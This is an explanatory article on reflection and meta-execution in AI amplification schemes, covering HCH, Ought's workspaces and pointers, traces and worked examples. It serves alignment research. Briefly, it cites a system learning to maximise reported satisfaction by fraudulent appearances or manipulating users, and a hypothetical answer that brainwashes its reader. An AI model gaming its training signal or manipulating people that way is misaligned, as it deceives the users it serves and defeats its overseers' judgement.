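# Reflection and meta-execution: how amplified agents reason about records of their own computation

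## Answering large questions with many small calls

Reflection and meta-execution are two proposed additions to amplification, a way of building a capable question-answering system from many short calls to a limited one, called the base agent. The base agent may be a person with a few minutes or a model that can take in only a little text at a time. It splits a hard question into sub-questions, gives these to copies of itself and combines the answers. Reflection lets such a system inspect its own computation, and meta-execution has a group of base agents deliberate about each step before the system takes it. The ideas come from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Paul Christiano described the scheme in a series of posts starting in 2016. By 2018 he was testing a version of it at the AI company OpenAI, while the non-profit Ought studied how far people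 could reason by dividing questions this way.

### Why build an overseer from small calls

Training a machine-learning model requires a signal of how well the model is doing. A program can supply this signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs or understand enough of the situation to judge whether a machine is doing them well, and the results can take years to appear. In practice, developers use a proxy that is easy to measure. In the paper's example, a system that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction may do so by maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating the users.

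Amplification is meant to build a better judge from judges that people already trust. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019, first published in October 2016) gives a small example. Suppose a question-answering system A does not know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with twenty seconds asks A how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together, which Christiano calls A⁺, have answered a question that A could not answer alone. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the later work for OpenAI, called the human's part in such a process "indirect supervision".

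Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk from that spring, gives a second motive. Whether a system is aligned depends on how it reaches decisions, and training only on results leaves that process unobserved. Ought wanted to supervise the reasoning itself, broken into steps small enough for a person to endorse each one. A bad outcome would then have to result from a series of endorsed steps. Ought described this as "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour but a much better starting point.

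### Amplification and distillation

The problem with A⁺ is the amount of computation it requires. If every worker has two helpers, a tree with twenty layers below the top contains more than two million workers. The solution is to alternate amplification with distillation, which trains a single fast model to give the answers that the slow group would give.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a human expert H receives a question Q, asks the current model X a fixed number k of sub-questions one after another, and then writes an answer A. They call this team Amplify^H(X) and store its work as a transcript, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A). A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate the expert's decisions, so the expert does not have to answer every training question. H′ and X together then answer new questions, and X learns to predict the final answers from the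 questions alone.

The model X starts out answering at random, so the expert H gets nothing useful from it, and X can only learn to answer questions that H answers unaided. Once X has learned those, H can use its answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns too. As this repeats, H working with X stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from the answers they produce together. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

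The paper tested this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph of 64 vertices and 128 edges. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the expert of how to break a question up, while the ordinary method used tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hand-written program, and the tasks were ones that an algorithm can split cleanly. The result is evidence that the training loop is stable, but it doesn't show whether people can break up the questions the method is meant for, as the paper acknowledges.

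Distillation also discards the tree. X learns from top-level questions and answers, and may reach the answers by a different route. One reader of Ought's talk objected that this defeats the purpose, because if only the final question-answer pairs survive, a few experts reasoning normally could produce the same pairs at less expense. The reader granted that decomposition makes sense for tasks too hard for any one person, which are the tasks the method is for. The objection still has some force against the second motive. The speaker wrote in later notes on the talk that the distilled network copies only the tree's input and output, and that checking whether it does so faithfully may take interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. The assurance that people endorsed every step therefore applies to the group's computation, but not automatically to the model that imitates it.

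### A multiplication in four workspaces

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a web page that was already online when Ought gave its talk in May 2018, describes what happens inside the group. Here H is a human worker who has 15 minutes for a short task, and f(x, n) is any procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. The simplest procedure, f(x, n) = H(x), gives the task to one worker and returns her answer. A better one passes the task down a line of workers, each of whom improves on her predecessor's notes. The third, which this report calls recursive delegation, lets each worker ask other workers sub-questions, and they may do the same.

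Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker sees a workspace that contains the question, a body for her sub-questions and their answers, and room for a reply. She splits 351 into 300 + 50 + 1. She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Her last sub-question is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019, and she sends the answer, 1,761,669, as her reply.

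| Worker | Question in her workspace | Her reply | What she does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,761,669 | How the others reached their answers |
| Second | What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 | The number 351, and the other workspaces |
| Third | What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 | The number 351, and the other workspaces |
| Fourth | What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 | That the sum is part of a multiplication |

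Any of the three helpers could have split her own question further. The second might have asked for 3 × 5019 and appended two zeros, and the top worker would still have seen 1,505,700.

A worker who waits for helpers uses up her 15 minutes, but stopping her clock would give her extra time to think, which the limit is meant to prevent. Ought preferred to stop the clock and also change the worker, so that each time the answer to a sub-question arrives, a new person takes over the workspace. Anything the previous person didn't write down is lost. This is an advantage for Ought, because everything the computation relies on has to appear in some workspace rather than build up unseen in someone's mind.

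The tree also has to stop growing, so each workspace has a budget of calls. A worker who asks a sub-question states how much of her budget it may use. For example, if the top worker has ten calls left and allows four for 300 × 5019, but that branch uses only three, she has seven left for everything else.

### Pointers and immutable messages

So far every piece of information has had to fit into a question that somebody can read. That rules out even simple tasks like sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could pass the list to the first worker. Ought deals with this by using pointers, which are labels that stand for data. If the top worker marks the two numbers in her sub-question as separate pieces, the next worker sees only "What is #1 × #2?" That worker can open #2 and find 5019, or leave both closed and pass them on in questions such as "Is #1 equal to 1?"

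A worker can often do useful work on data she never opens. For example, to find the length of list #1, she asks whether the list is empty. If it is, she replies 0. Otherwise, she asks for the rest of the list after its first item, asks for the length of that, and adds 1. Her steps are the same whether the list contains names or the sentences of a novel.

The messages behind the pointers are immutable, so no worker can change one after it is created. A worker who receives the request "Sort the list #1" builds a new list and returns a pointer to it, say #2. Anyone else who holds #1 still has the list in its old order. Ought uses this rule to keep each worker's job simple, since she only has to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who asked. If she could change shared data in place, her edit might disrupt a computation in a distant branch of the tree, and she would have to know who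 else was using the data and for what.

Recursion and pointers together can run any algorithm. For example, each worker can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, while looking at one cell of its tape. So, as Ought points out, when a tree of workers fails at a problem, it is because the workers did not come up with the right program through short tasks, not because the framework could not run it. Ought mainly set out to study whether workers could come up with the right programs this way for most important problems.

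### HCH, the limit without a budget

If the tree has no budget and can grow without limit, it is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published on 29 January 2016. In his definition, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he then knew to state precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" might mean, but said it had plenty of problems.

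One can reach nearly the same object by starting from nothing and amplifying repeatedly. Let ∅ be a system that never answers. Then ∅⁺ is a human working without useful help, ∅⁺⁺ is a human who can consult ∅⁺, and each further step adds a layer. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano argues that under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. Nobody could ever run this fixed point, but practical schemes can aim to approximate it, and they can't do any task that it couldn't.

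Readers of the HCH post asked how the recursion ends. It ends if Hugh answers the questions he can and otherwise asks smaller ones, but not if he passes each question on unchanged. One commenter gave the example of Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. He sees that three lemmas would suffice and asks a copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on the first lemma finds that it needs lemmas of its own, and this continues until a copy receives a lemma it can prove directly. Another commenter worried that the definition might admit strange solutions, such as an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano conceded that HCH has no unique definition where the recursion does not end, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

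Estimates of what such a tree could do are guesses. Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions. He guessed that with pointers the group might get from no calculus to general relativity, and said that most people were less optimistic. A full tree of that shape would take about 1.1 billion person-days. His questioner replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano had recognized this problem in 2016, when he gave the hard case of people who had never met calculus and had a day each to write a good textbook on relativity. No single copy would understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over a great many of them, who must still somehow produce sentences that explain it correctly.

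### What no worker can see

The multiplication example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the second worker had swapped two digits and replied 1,505,070. The fourth worker would have added her three numbers correctly, and the top worker would have returned 1,761,039. As Ought notes, a wrong reply from one worker can spoil the overall answer if those who use it are not careful, and the chance that some call fails rises with the number of calls. If each call independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing, a tree of a thousand calls has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one failure.

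A careful top worker might catch a slip like that by asking for the product a second time, but other failures involve no slip. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a circle of three questions, in which answering A requires the answer to B, B requires the answer to C, and C requires the answer to A. Each worker asks a sensible question, and none of them can tell that the questions form a circle. A budget would eventually stop the loop, but no one would learn why the calls had run out. Ought had this sort of breakdown in mind when it warned that failures might go unnoticed in a large tree because "no one can see the big picture". Each workspace records one link of the loop, but recursive delegation by itself gives no worker a way to open these workspaces and find it.

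## Reflection: making a computation available for inspection

Reflection lets a worker open the other workspaces. In Ought's version, she types "reflect" and the system returns a pointer, say #1, to the whole tree of workspaces. She doesn't have to read the tree herself, and it may be too large for her to read. Instead, she passes the pointer to new workers and asks them questions about it, as she might with a pointer to a long book. Ought describes this as the group understanding one of its computations after the fact.

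Reification is the computer science term for turning a computation into data that someone can examine, and the stored record is called a trace. An amplified agent reflects when it reifies its own computation and asks questions about the trace. Since messages in Ought's framework are immutable, #1 presumably stands for the tree as it was when the worker gave the command. The workers who then inspect the tree have their own workspaces, which are created too late to be part of #1, but anyone can inspect those workspaces by giving the command again.

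### Questions a worker can ask about the tree

Ought's first example is a question about how much budget the sub-computations spent on each kind of operation. The answer is a profile, the sort of report programmers use to find the slow part of a program. Workers can compile one without anyone seeing more than one workspace. Each worker notes what her workspace spent, asks for the profiles of the branches below it, and adds up the figures.

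A profile would expose the circle of questions A, B and C by showing that almost all of the budget goes to those three. A worker could also catch the circle earlier by checking whether the question she is about to pass on already appears in a workspace above hers. If the wording has changed, somebody has to judge whether the two questions mean the same thing.

In Ought's next example, a worker asks whether any explicit search during the computation covered more than a million possibilities. The answer is no, and the largest covered 220. Ought doesn't say why a worker would ask this, but one likely reason is that the best-looking of a million candidates may be the one that fooled whoever judged them. People relying on the computation's result would want to know that such a selection took place, and no single worker is well placed to notice it. If a worker splits a search into 2,000 parts and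 each helper looks through 1,000 items, the group has searched two million items, although no workspace lists more than 2,000. The word "explicit" matters because a trace includes searches that workers carry out by asking questions, but not searches inside a worker's head.

A worker can also use reflection before she replies, if the trace includes her ancestors, meaning the workspace that her question came from, the one above that, and so on up to the top. In Ought's example, a worker doesn't know which unit the person above her wants. Instead of sending a follow-up question, she gives new workers a pointer to the trace and asks them "What unit would be most useful to return". They read the ancestors and answer square metres, so she sees only the name of a unit.

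Ought adds that this can replace communication only when people keep little relevant information in their heads that isn't also in their workspaces. Doing this also makes it harder to follow Ought's suggestion of saving replies and reusing them when the same question comes up, because the system can't give everyone the same saved reply once replies depend on who is asking.

### Filling a bathtub with dimes

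In one of Ought's sample workspaces, the question is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub, and a helper reports the volume of a dime as 0.34 cubic centimetres. If the workers left out their units, the example would become a failure in which nobody makes an obvious mistake.

| Worker | Question | What her workspace contains | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | How many US dimes would fill a bathtub? | The replies 300 and 0.34, and the division 300 / 0.34 | About 882 |
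| Bathtub | What is the volume of a bathtub? | A sub-question, "How many litres does a full bathtub hold?", with the answer 300 | 300 |
| Dime | What is the volume of a US dime? | A diameter of 1.79 cm and a thickness of 0.135 cm | 0.34 |

Three hundred litres is 300,000 cubic centimetres, so the top worker should have divided 300,000 by 0.34. That gives about 882,000 coins, ignoring the gaps between them, so her answer is a thousand times too small.

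The usual ways of checking an answer don't help much here. If she asks for the bathtub's volume again, another worker who thinks in litres will also reply 300. If she multiplies back, 882 × 0.34 comes to 300, which seems to confirm the result. She might realise that 882 dimes would fit in a large mug, but she would have no such intuition about quantities she had never handled.

A rule about always stating units would prevent the mistake of leaving one out, but people have that rule because they have met this problem many times. Reflection should also help with mismatches that nobody has yet made a rule about. Here the top worker gives the command, receives #1, and asks four short questions.

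| Question about the tree | What the helper opens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which replies does the final number in #1 depend on? | The top workspace | 300, from the bathtub worker, and 0.34, from the dime worker |
| What unit was the bathtub worker using? | The bathtub workspace | Litres |
| What unit was the dime worker using? | The dime workspace | Cubic centimetres |
| Can you divide litres by cubic centimetres without converting? | Nothing | No, a litre is 1,000 cubic centimetres |

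She then asks for 300,000 / 0.34 and replies that it takes about 882,000 dimes. No helper opened more than one workspace, and the last one didn't need to know that the problem involved a bathtub.

This worked because the bathtub worker had asked a sub-question about litres. If she had typed 300 from memory, only she would have known the unit. A helper could have reported that the unit was missing, but not what it was. The top worker would then have had to ask for the bathtub's volume again, this time in cubic centimetres.

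### What the record contains

In its talk on factored cognition, Ought (2018) described the system precisely enough to determine what a full trace would contain. A worker sees a context, which is a fixed version of a workspace, and chooses an action, such as asking a sub-question. A mechanical rule called the transition function then produces new contexts from that context and action. After a sub-question, for example, it produces an updated version of the worker's workspace and a new workspace for whoever will answer. A full trace therefore consists of every context and the action a worker chose in it. This includes the questions and replies, any scratchpad notes, the pointers that workers opened, and the budget they gave each branch.

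Workers carry out the computation by sending each other questions and answers, and the system stores both. They can't influence each other in any other way, so this record is complete for messages between workers. Giving each workspace to a different person keeps anyone from building up knowledge outside the record.

But the record doesn't contain what happens between seeing a context and choosing an action. For a person this is a few minutes of thought, and for a neural network it is the internal calculations. The trace of the dime problem includes the division of 300 by 0.34, but not whether the top worker thought about units and dismissed the worry or never thought about them. It also doesn't include why she asked about two volumes instead of asking how many dimes fit in a litre.

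Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, later wrote that the aim was reasoning that is "legible, complete, and causally responsible for the conclusions". He argued that splitting the reasoning into steps that don't share the larger context is a way to enforce completeness and causal responsibility. A language model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, guarantees neither, since the model may reach the answer by another route. Stuhlmüller did not say that splitting makes the steps legible. The system stored the bathtub worker's whole reply, for example, but a reader can't tell what "300" means without opening another workspace.

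The record's completeness also depends on how people build and run the software. Ought's taxonomy considers letting workers overwrite parts of a workspace. In that design, the volume of the dime is stored in a register (a named slot) until a worker sends another result to the same slot. Anyone who inspected the tree afterwards would find the 0.34 only if the system had kept the earlier version. Christiano's *dwimmer*, an interpreter for asking and answering questions of this kind, lets its user delete a variable, and the system can then reclaim the memory if nothing else refers to it. This saves space, but the deleted value can't be inspected later. Even with perfect storage, a person who works in two branches may remember something from one and use it in the other, and no message will record it.

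### Reflection in programming languages

Programming languages had reflection long before anyone proposed amplification. Brian Cantwell Smith thought of it in June 1976, during a summer at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, while trying to describe a knowledge-representation language called KRL in KRL itself as an exercise. He kept the idea after giving up the exercise, and his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), presented 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp in which a program can inspect and change its own operation.

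An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and programmers can write one in the same language that it interprets. Normally such an interpreter only models how the language works and has no connection to whatever is running the program. Smith connected the two in 3-Lisp. Conceptually, an interpreter written in 3-Lisp runs each 3-Lisp program, another copy of the interpreter runs that one, and so on without end. When a program calls a reflective procedure, the procedure runs one level up, where the values of the program's variables and the work it still has to do are ordinary data. The procedure can read this data, alter it, and let the program continue. Although the tower of interpreters is infinite by definition, Smith showed that a finite machine can run it. In practice, a program that climbs two levels does not need the levels above them.

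Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, summarised Smith's subject as programs with access to their own text and the context in which they run. According to *3-lisp*, a web page about the language, what Smith called reflection is now more often called reification. It helps to distinguish the two terms when discussing amplification, because reasoning about a computation may not be easy even when software can easily turn it into data.

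Smith required a reflective system to do three things: make a full description of its state available at any point, resume from that description even after someone has changed it, and allow the procedures that do the inspecting to be inspected in the same way, to any depth. Ought's command allows inspection, including inspection of the inspectors, because they also work in workspaces. But it doesn't let anyone alter a finished workspace and continue from there. A worker who finds a fault has to ask new questions and build a corrected answer, as the top worker did with the dimes.

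Ought separately considered an idea that would supply some of what is missing: workspaces that persist after the reply, so that later workers can keep improving them. When a worker changed a reply, the system would mark the workspace above as stale and assign someone to review it again. A helper who found the bathtub error could then correct that reply to 300,000 cubic centimetres, and the correction would pass up through the workspaces to the final answer.

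A deeper difference is that 3-Lisp contains an explicit account of its own interpreter, so a reflective procedure has access to the rule that determines what the program does next. In amplification, the worker and the transition function together act as the interpreter. Nobody has an explicit account of the worker, so the group can read what its members did but can't derive what they would have done with a different question.

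Smith also noticed that even a complete program can leave out the principles that make it coherent. He had 3-Lisp running within a few weeks, but needed the rest of the year to explain in plain English why it was the way it was. A large trace could likewise record every step but not the overall plan.

Morgan (2013), in *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems*, came closer to Ought's purpose for reflection. He built a Lisp-like system that automatically keeps an audit trail of every process, including the processes that analyse audit trails. He demonstrated it with an AI program that plans in simple English how to build things out of blocks. When a plan fails, the program uses the audit trail to work out which of its own thinking processes was responsible, and learns to plan better. Morgan argued that the time required grows only in proportion to the number of reflective layers.

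This is evidence that a program can use its own trace to locate a fault. But Morgan's program worked in a small simulated world, where it could compare what it expected with what happened to the blocks. The worker who calculated 882 had no visible result, such as a failed tower, that showed something was wrong.

### Reflect commands in early amplification software

Christiano's *alba*, the code for a proposed training scheme called ALBA, includes a "reflect" command that does less than the one in Ought's taxonomy. It returns a pointer to the agent that runs it. In Christiano's example, someone asks an agent who it is, and the agent runs the command, receives the pointer @1, and replies "I am @1". The documentation has separate commands for viewing messages and questioning agents, so anyone who receives @1 can question that agent but doesn't get a record of its work.

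Questioning an agent could still recover some of what a trace leaves out. Agents in ALBA are immutable, so each new question to @1 goes to the same saved state, with no memory of earlier questions. Ten helpers could each ask the bathtub worker what unit she meant without influencing her answers to the others. But each answer would be a new report about her reasoning, and it could be wrong. The method also requires a digital worker, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind. Ought instead showed the old workspace to someone new.

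In its talk, Ought showed a JavaScript version of parts of ALBA. Its reflect command returned a pointer to the current context, which in the talk's terms is one version of one workspace. Ought was also building its own prototypes. *Mosaic* was a web app for answering questions recursively with pointers, and Patchwork was a command-line program with better support for automation and multiple users. Ought's *Progress update* (2018), from July, describes both without mentioning a reflect command, though either may have had one.

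By then Ought had tried its ideas only in informal single-user experiments in Mosaic. A person who builds a whole tree alone has seen all of it, so these experiments could not have tested whether isolated workers can understand a tree through a pointer. The command for reifying the whole tree seems to have been a proposal that nobody had yet tried at any scale.

Ought later used traces in practice to debug its system. Stuhlmüller wrote that Ought's developers had begun recording the function calls that corresponded to steps of reasoning. One of the system's tasks was to find out whether a scientific paper used a placebo and, if so, what it was. If the system got this wrong, a developer could zoom in on a step and look at its inputs and outputs to find the error. The developer was outside the system and could look at as many steps as she liked, whereas reflection requires workers inside the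 system to do the same job when each sees only a small part of the trace.

### The bootstrapping objection

Ought itself raised the most serious doubt about this. Understanding a large computation is hard when nobody can see more than a small part of it, probably for the same reasons that other hard problems are difficult to solve in small pieces. If workers could do it, they could find out what was stopping them from solving those other problems and fix it. But if they can't yet combine small pieces of reasoning well, they may not be able to understand the computation either, so they might need to be able to reflect before they could develop that ability.

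The objection is most convincing when a fault involves the computation as a whole. Suppose a thousand workers are assessing whether a policy is fair. Half take "fair" to mean equal treatment, and the other half take it to mean equal results. Each workspace may be sensible by itself, and the two meanings may appear in distant branches. Comparing every pair of workspaces would take 499,500 comparisons, and someone would first have to think to compare what the workers mean by "fair".

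The best reply is that workers can find many faults without understanding the whole tree. For some checks, a worker can summarize a branch in a short answer using only the workspace at the top of that branch and the short answers for the branches below. Checking the budget works this way because each branch's summary is one number, and so does the dime problem, where the summary is the unit of a reply. Such a check takes roughly n short calls for a tree of n workspaces, and no call gets harder as the tree grows. Checking the meaning of "fair" is harder because a short summary may leave out the detail that conflicts with another branch.

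The checks don't have to find every failure. In the earlier example, a thousand calls had a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. If workers find and correct nine failures out of ten, the chance that one remains falls to about 9.5 per cent. Alternatively, the group could run a tree of ten thousand calls with the same 63 per cent risk and use some of the extra calls for better checks. Reflection could then improve gradually, much as the model and the expert improve together in amplification's training loop.

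This calculation assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. If workers correct every unit error but miss every change of meaning, changes of meaning will be as frequent as before, and a tree ten times larger will contain about ten times as many. The reply is therefore a good argument that reflection can remove routine faults, but a much weaker argument that it will let a group understand computations it otherwise couldn't.

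An experiment could test how well workers find faults in a tree when each sees only part of it. Researchers could take finished trees of ten, a hundred and a thousand workspaces and plant faults such as mismatched units, circular questions and words that change meaning between branches. One group of workers would start from a pointer to the tree and search for the faults, each seeing one workspace at a time. A second group would have the same number of calls but no pointer, so it could only rework the original question. A reader who sees the whole tree would give a rough upper limit on how many faults anyone could find.

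If the objection is right, the isolated workers should do worse as the trees grow, until the pointer gives them no advantage over the second group. If partial checks are enough, the workers should keep finding unit errors and circles in trees of any size, and extra calls should help them find more of the changes in meaning.

Ought planned a simpler experiment in the summer of 2018. About five participants would answer questions while a manager passed tasks between them by hand, to see how much harder breaking up a problem becomes when the workers really are isolated. The results would bear on the difficulty behind the objection, but not on whether the participants could find a fault in the tree they made.

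## Meta-execution: deliberating about each step before taking it

When the top worker in the bathtub problem received 300 and 0.34, she divided one by the other and replied. Reflection could expose her mistake only after she had made it. In meta-execution, a group of base agents first works out what someone in her position should do, and the system then takes the step they recommend. Ought describes this as the group understanding a computation ahead of time, "through careful planning".

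Christiano had proposed the method by October 2016. He starts with an agent A that competently pursues some set of values, and wants to use copies of A to build a more powerful and more robust agent with the same values. The copies carry out a decision process together by answering one question after another about what should happen next.

### Christiano's procedure

The copies work with messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A tree of short messages can therefore represent an object of any size. When an input arrives, the system writes the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" In a chatbot, [red] might point to notes on the conversation so far and [blue] to the user's latest remark. The system shows this question to a copy of A, which sees the words and the two labels but not the notes or the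 remark. The copy can then do one of four things.

| Operation | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Open a pointer | The text behind it, with any pointers in that text still closed |
| Create an agent | A pointer to a fresh copy of A |
| Send a message to an agent | That agent's reply |
| Reply | Nothing, because replying ends its part in the computation |

Unless it has replied, the agent looks at the result and chooses its next action. It can include its own pointers in the messages it sends, so it can pass [blue] to a helper without opening it. A reply goes back to the agent that sent the question. The top agent's reply specifies what the whole system should do.

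Creating an agent and writing to it are separate operations, which makes follow-up questions possible. In Ought's example, a worker asks agent @1 for the size of a football field. She gets the answer, 4,351 square metres, and @2, a pointer to the agent in its state after answering. She can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?" and get 7,140 square metres. The question would make little sense to @1, which has no memory of the first exchange. A worker can also pass these pointers to other agents, for example by asking one agent to run a debate between two others and list their arguments.

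A budget keeps the process finite, much as in recursive delegation. Christiano suggests giving the top agent about 10⁹ operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but its reply can be an error message that explains the overrun and requests more operations.

Christiano's code expresses the scheme in one line: `lambda A : Meta(HCH(A, n))`. HCH(A, n) is a tree of copies of A that consult one another on a total budget of n, so it is a finite version of the endless tree described earlier. The tree can only answer questions, and Meta turns it into something that acts. Each time an input arrives, Meta passes the question about [red] and [blue] to the tree, carries out the answer and saves the new state. The `lambda A` means that A can be any base agent. Nested messages and pointers to agents come from Christiano's earlier proposals.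 Meta-execution adds the indirection of having the tree answer a question about what an agent should do.

### Turning the answer into an action

The top agent replies with a message, which may be vague or full of closed pointers, but a chat window needs specific characters. The system therefore asks "What string should the agent output?" and then "And what state should the agent end up in?" It can save the state without reading it, because a state is itself a message.

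The string takes longer. Suppose the answer is "No". The system asks for the first character, then for the rest of the string. For each character, it asks for the ASCII code, the number computers commonly use to represent it. The code for N is 78, but this number also arrives as a message, so the system asks whether the integer is zero and whether it is even or odd.

Christiano doesn't spell out the rest of the procedure, but repeated halving would complete it. Halving 78 and dropping remainders gives 39, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0. From 78 down to 1, the numbers are even, odd, odd, odd, even, even and odd. Writing 0 for even and 1 for odd gives the binary digits of 78 from right to left. Reading 78 this way takes fifteen yes-or-no questions, eight about whether a number is zero and seven about whether it is even.

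A simple program can check that a reply is "yes" or "no" without understanding any language, and repeat the question if it isn't. This guarantees that the output has the right form, but not that it is correct. If an agent wrongly says that 78 is odd, the program will read 79, and the user will see "Oo" instead of "No".

### Replacing each worker with a group

Ought describes meta-execution for any mechanism M(H) that solves tasks by calling a worker H. Each call gives H a context, such as a workspace, and H returns an action that seems good to her, but nobody sees how she chose it. Ought then replaces H with X, which gives the mechanism M(X). Whenever M(X) needs an action, X gives M(H) a new task, "What action should we take in context #1?", and returns the action M(H) chooses. Since X is a run of M(H), the whole mechanism is M(M(H)).

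The outer M works on the original task and uses an inner M to choose each step. In the bathtub problem, the outer workspace contains the replies 300 and 0.34. Meta-execution passes this workspace, as #1, to a new run of M(H), which chooses the next action. One inner worker might ask what operation the question requires, and another might ask whether the two volumes use the same unit. If they find that the units differ, the run returns the action "ask for the volume of a bathtub in cubic centimetres", and the outer computation continues with that action.

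The inner workers might still not think of units, since they are the same kind of people as before and each has the same 15 minutes. But some of the thinking that used to happen in one worker's head now happens in workspaces, which the system stores. If nobody asked about units, a reader can see that in the trace. The inner workers' own choices are still as opaque as H's were, because H still makes the lowest-level decisions.

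Recursive delegation also lets a worker ask for advice on how to approach a question, but only after she has read it, and she decides by herself whether to ask. In M(M(H)), a group of workers chooses every step of the outer computation, including whether to ask a sub-question.

### A question that nobody reads whole

An invented example, the question "Is ice hot?", shows how little each agent needs to look at. Its text follows Ought's method of putting words and letters behind pointers.

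| Pointer | What an agent sees on opening it |
|---|---|
| #1 | A question whose first word is #2 and whose other words are in #3 |
| #2 | A word made up of the letter #4 and then the letters in #5 |
| #3 | The list with word #6 followed by word #7 |
| #4 | I |
| #5 | The list that contains only letter #8 |
| #8 | s |

Pointers #6 and #7 lead to "ice" and "hot" in the same way. Five agents can now settle what to do.

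| Agent | Message it receives | Words it reads | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | What action should we take in context #1? | None | Reply with #9 |
| Grammarian | What does a question of three words ask if it starts with #2? | Is | Whether the thing named by the next word has the property named by the last |
| Comparer | Does the thing named by #6 have the property named by #7? | None | No, sent as a closed pointer, #9 |
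| Property reader | What does the property #7 mean, in measurable terms? | hot | A temperature above about 40 °C |
| Thing reader | What is the usual temperature of the thing named by #6? | ice | 0 °C or below |

The planner opens #1 and #3 and sees that the question has three words, but not what they are. It asks the grammarian about the first word, then gives the other two to the comparer. The comparer learns that the property requires a temperature above about 40 °C and that the thing is at 0 °C or below, so it answers no without ever learning that the thing is ice. The planner passes the answer up without opening it, and the system parses it into the two letters of "No".

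Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* claims that meta-execution can potentially answer a query without any individual considering anything as complex as the query itself. He wants this mainly to protect the agents from harmful inputs. The pieces each agent considers can be larger than single letters. He suggests that agents could handle a thousand-word message by looking at whole sentences, and break sentences into words only when they need to be more careful.

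The method is harder to apply when a word's meaning depends on the words around it. If the question is "Is jazz hot?", the property reader will again reply with a temperature, and the thing reader will reply that music doesn't have one. The comparer can recover by asking what else #7 could mean when someone says it of a kind of music. But it first needs to notice that something is wrong, whereas a person who read all three words would understand the question immediately.

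Christiano accepts that the group will lose some abilities for this reason. A person may be able to translate French sentences without being able to explain how, and she can use this skill only on a sentence she can see. If no worker sees the whole sentence, the translation will get worse, and after enough levels of amplification the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He thinks the loss may be acceptable if the group can still learn to use outside knowledge, including what human experts know.

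### What each level costs

Suppose that a mechanism M(H) solves a task with 20 decisions, each taking one call to a worker, and that a group needs 50 calls to deliberate about one decision. The last column below is based on Ought's assumption of 15 minutes per worker.

| Mechanism | Calls | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| M(H) | 20 | 5 hours |
| M(M(H)) | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 250 hours |
| M(M(M(H))) | 20 × 50 × 50 = 50,000 | 12,500 hours |

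With one level of meta-execution, each of the 20 decisions becomes a run of 50 calls. With another level, each of those 1,000 calls also becomes a run of 50. In general, k levels require 20 × 50ᵏ calls, not counting the calls needed to parse the results. The last row represents more than six years of full-time work on a task that one person might have finished in a day. Many workers could share the work, but they could not do it all at once because a decision often depends on the result of the previous one.

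Distillation can stop the number of calls from multiplying at every level. If a model learns to reach a group's decision in one call instead of 50, it can replace the group. Using this model as the base agent brings the task back to 20 calls, and a further level of deliberation then raises the total to 1,000 calls instead of 50,000. The reduction depends on how well the model imitates the group.

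### Reusing decisions

Caching is another way to reduce computation. The system saves each action a worker chooses, along with exactly what she saw. When another worker would see the same thing, the system reuses the saved action instead of calling her. Ought points out that caching is especially powerful with pointers. If a worker chose an action without opening a pointer, her choice cannot have depended on the pointer's contents, so the system can reuse the action even when those contents differ.

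Ought's example is the procedure described earlier for finding the length of a list. Two saved workspaces are enough to capture it, one for an empty list and one for a non-empty list. Once the system has these, it can work out the structure of the calculation for any list without asking a person again.

The same applies to "Is ice hot?" If the next question is "Is tea hot?", the planner and the grammarian can repeat their earlier steps exactly. The property reader can too, because the last word hasn't changed. The thing reader has to make new choices because it finds "tea" in place of "ice". If it replies "about 60 °C", the comparer must also choose again, since it now sees a different temperature. The planner can still repeat its steps, because the comparer's answer arrives as a closed pointer whether it is yes or no.

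Meta-execution allows a lot of this kind of reuse because each situation starts out behind a pointer. Every inner run begins with the same visible text, "What action should we take in context #1?", so an agent needs to make the first decision only once. As agents open more of a situation, the system can reuse less of their work.

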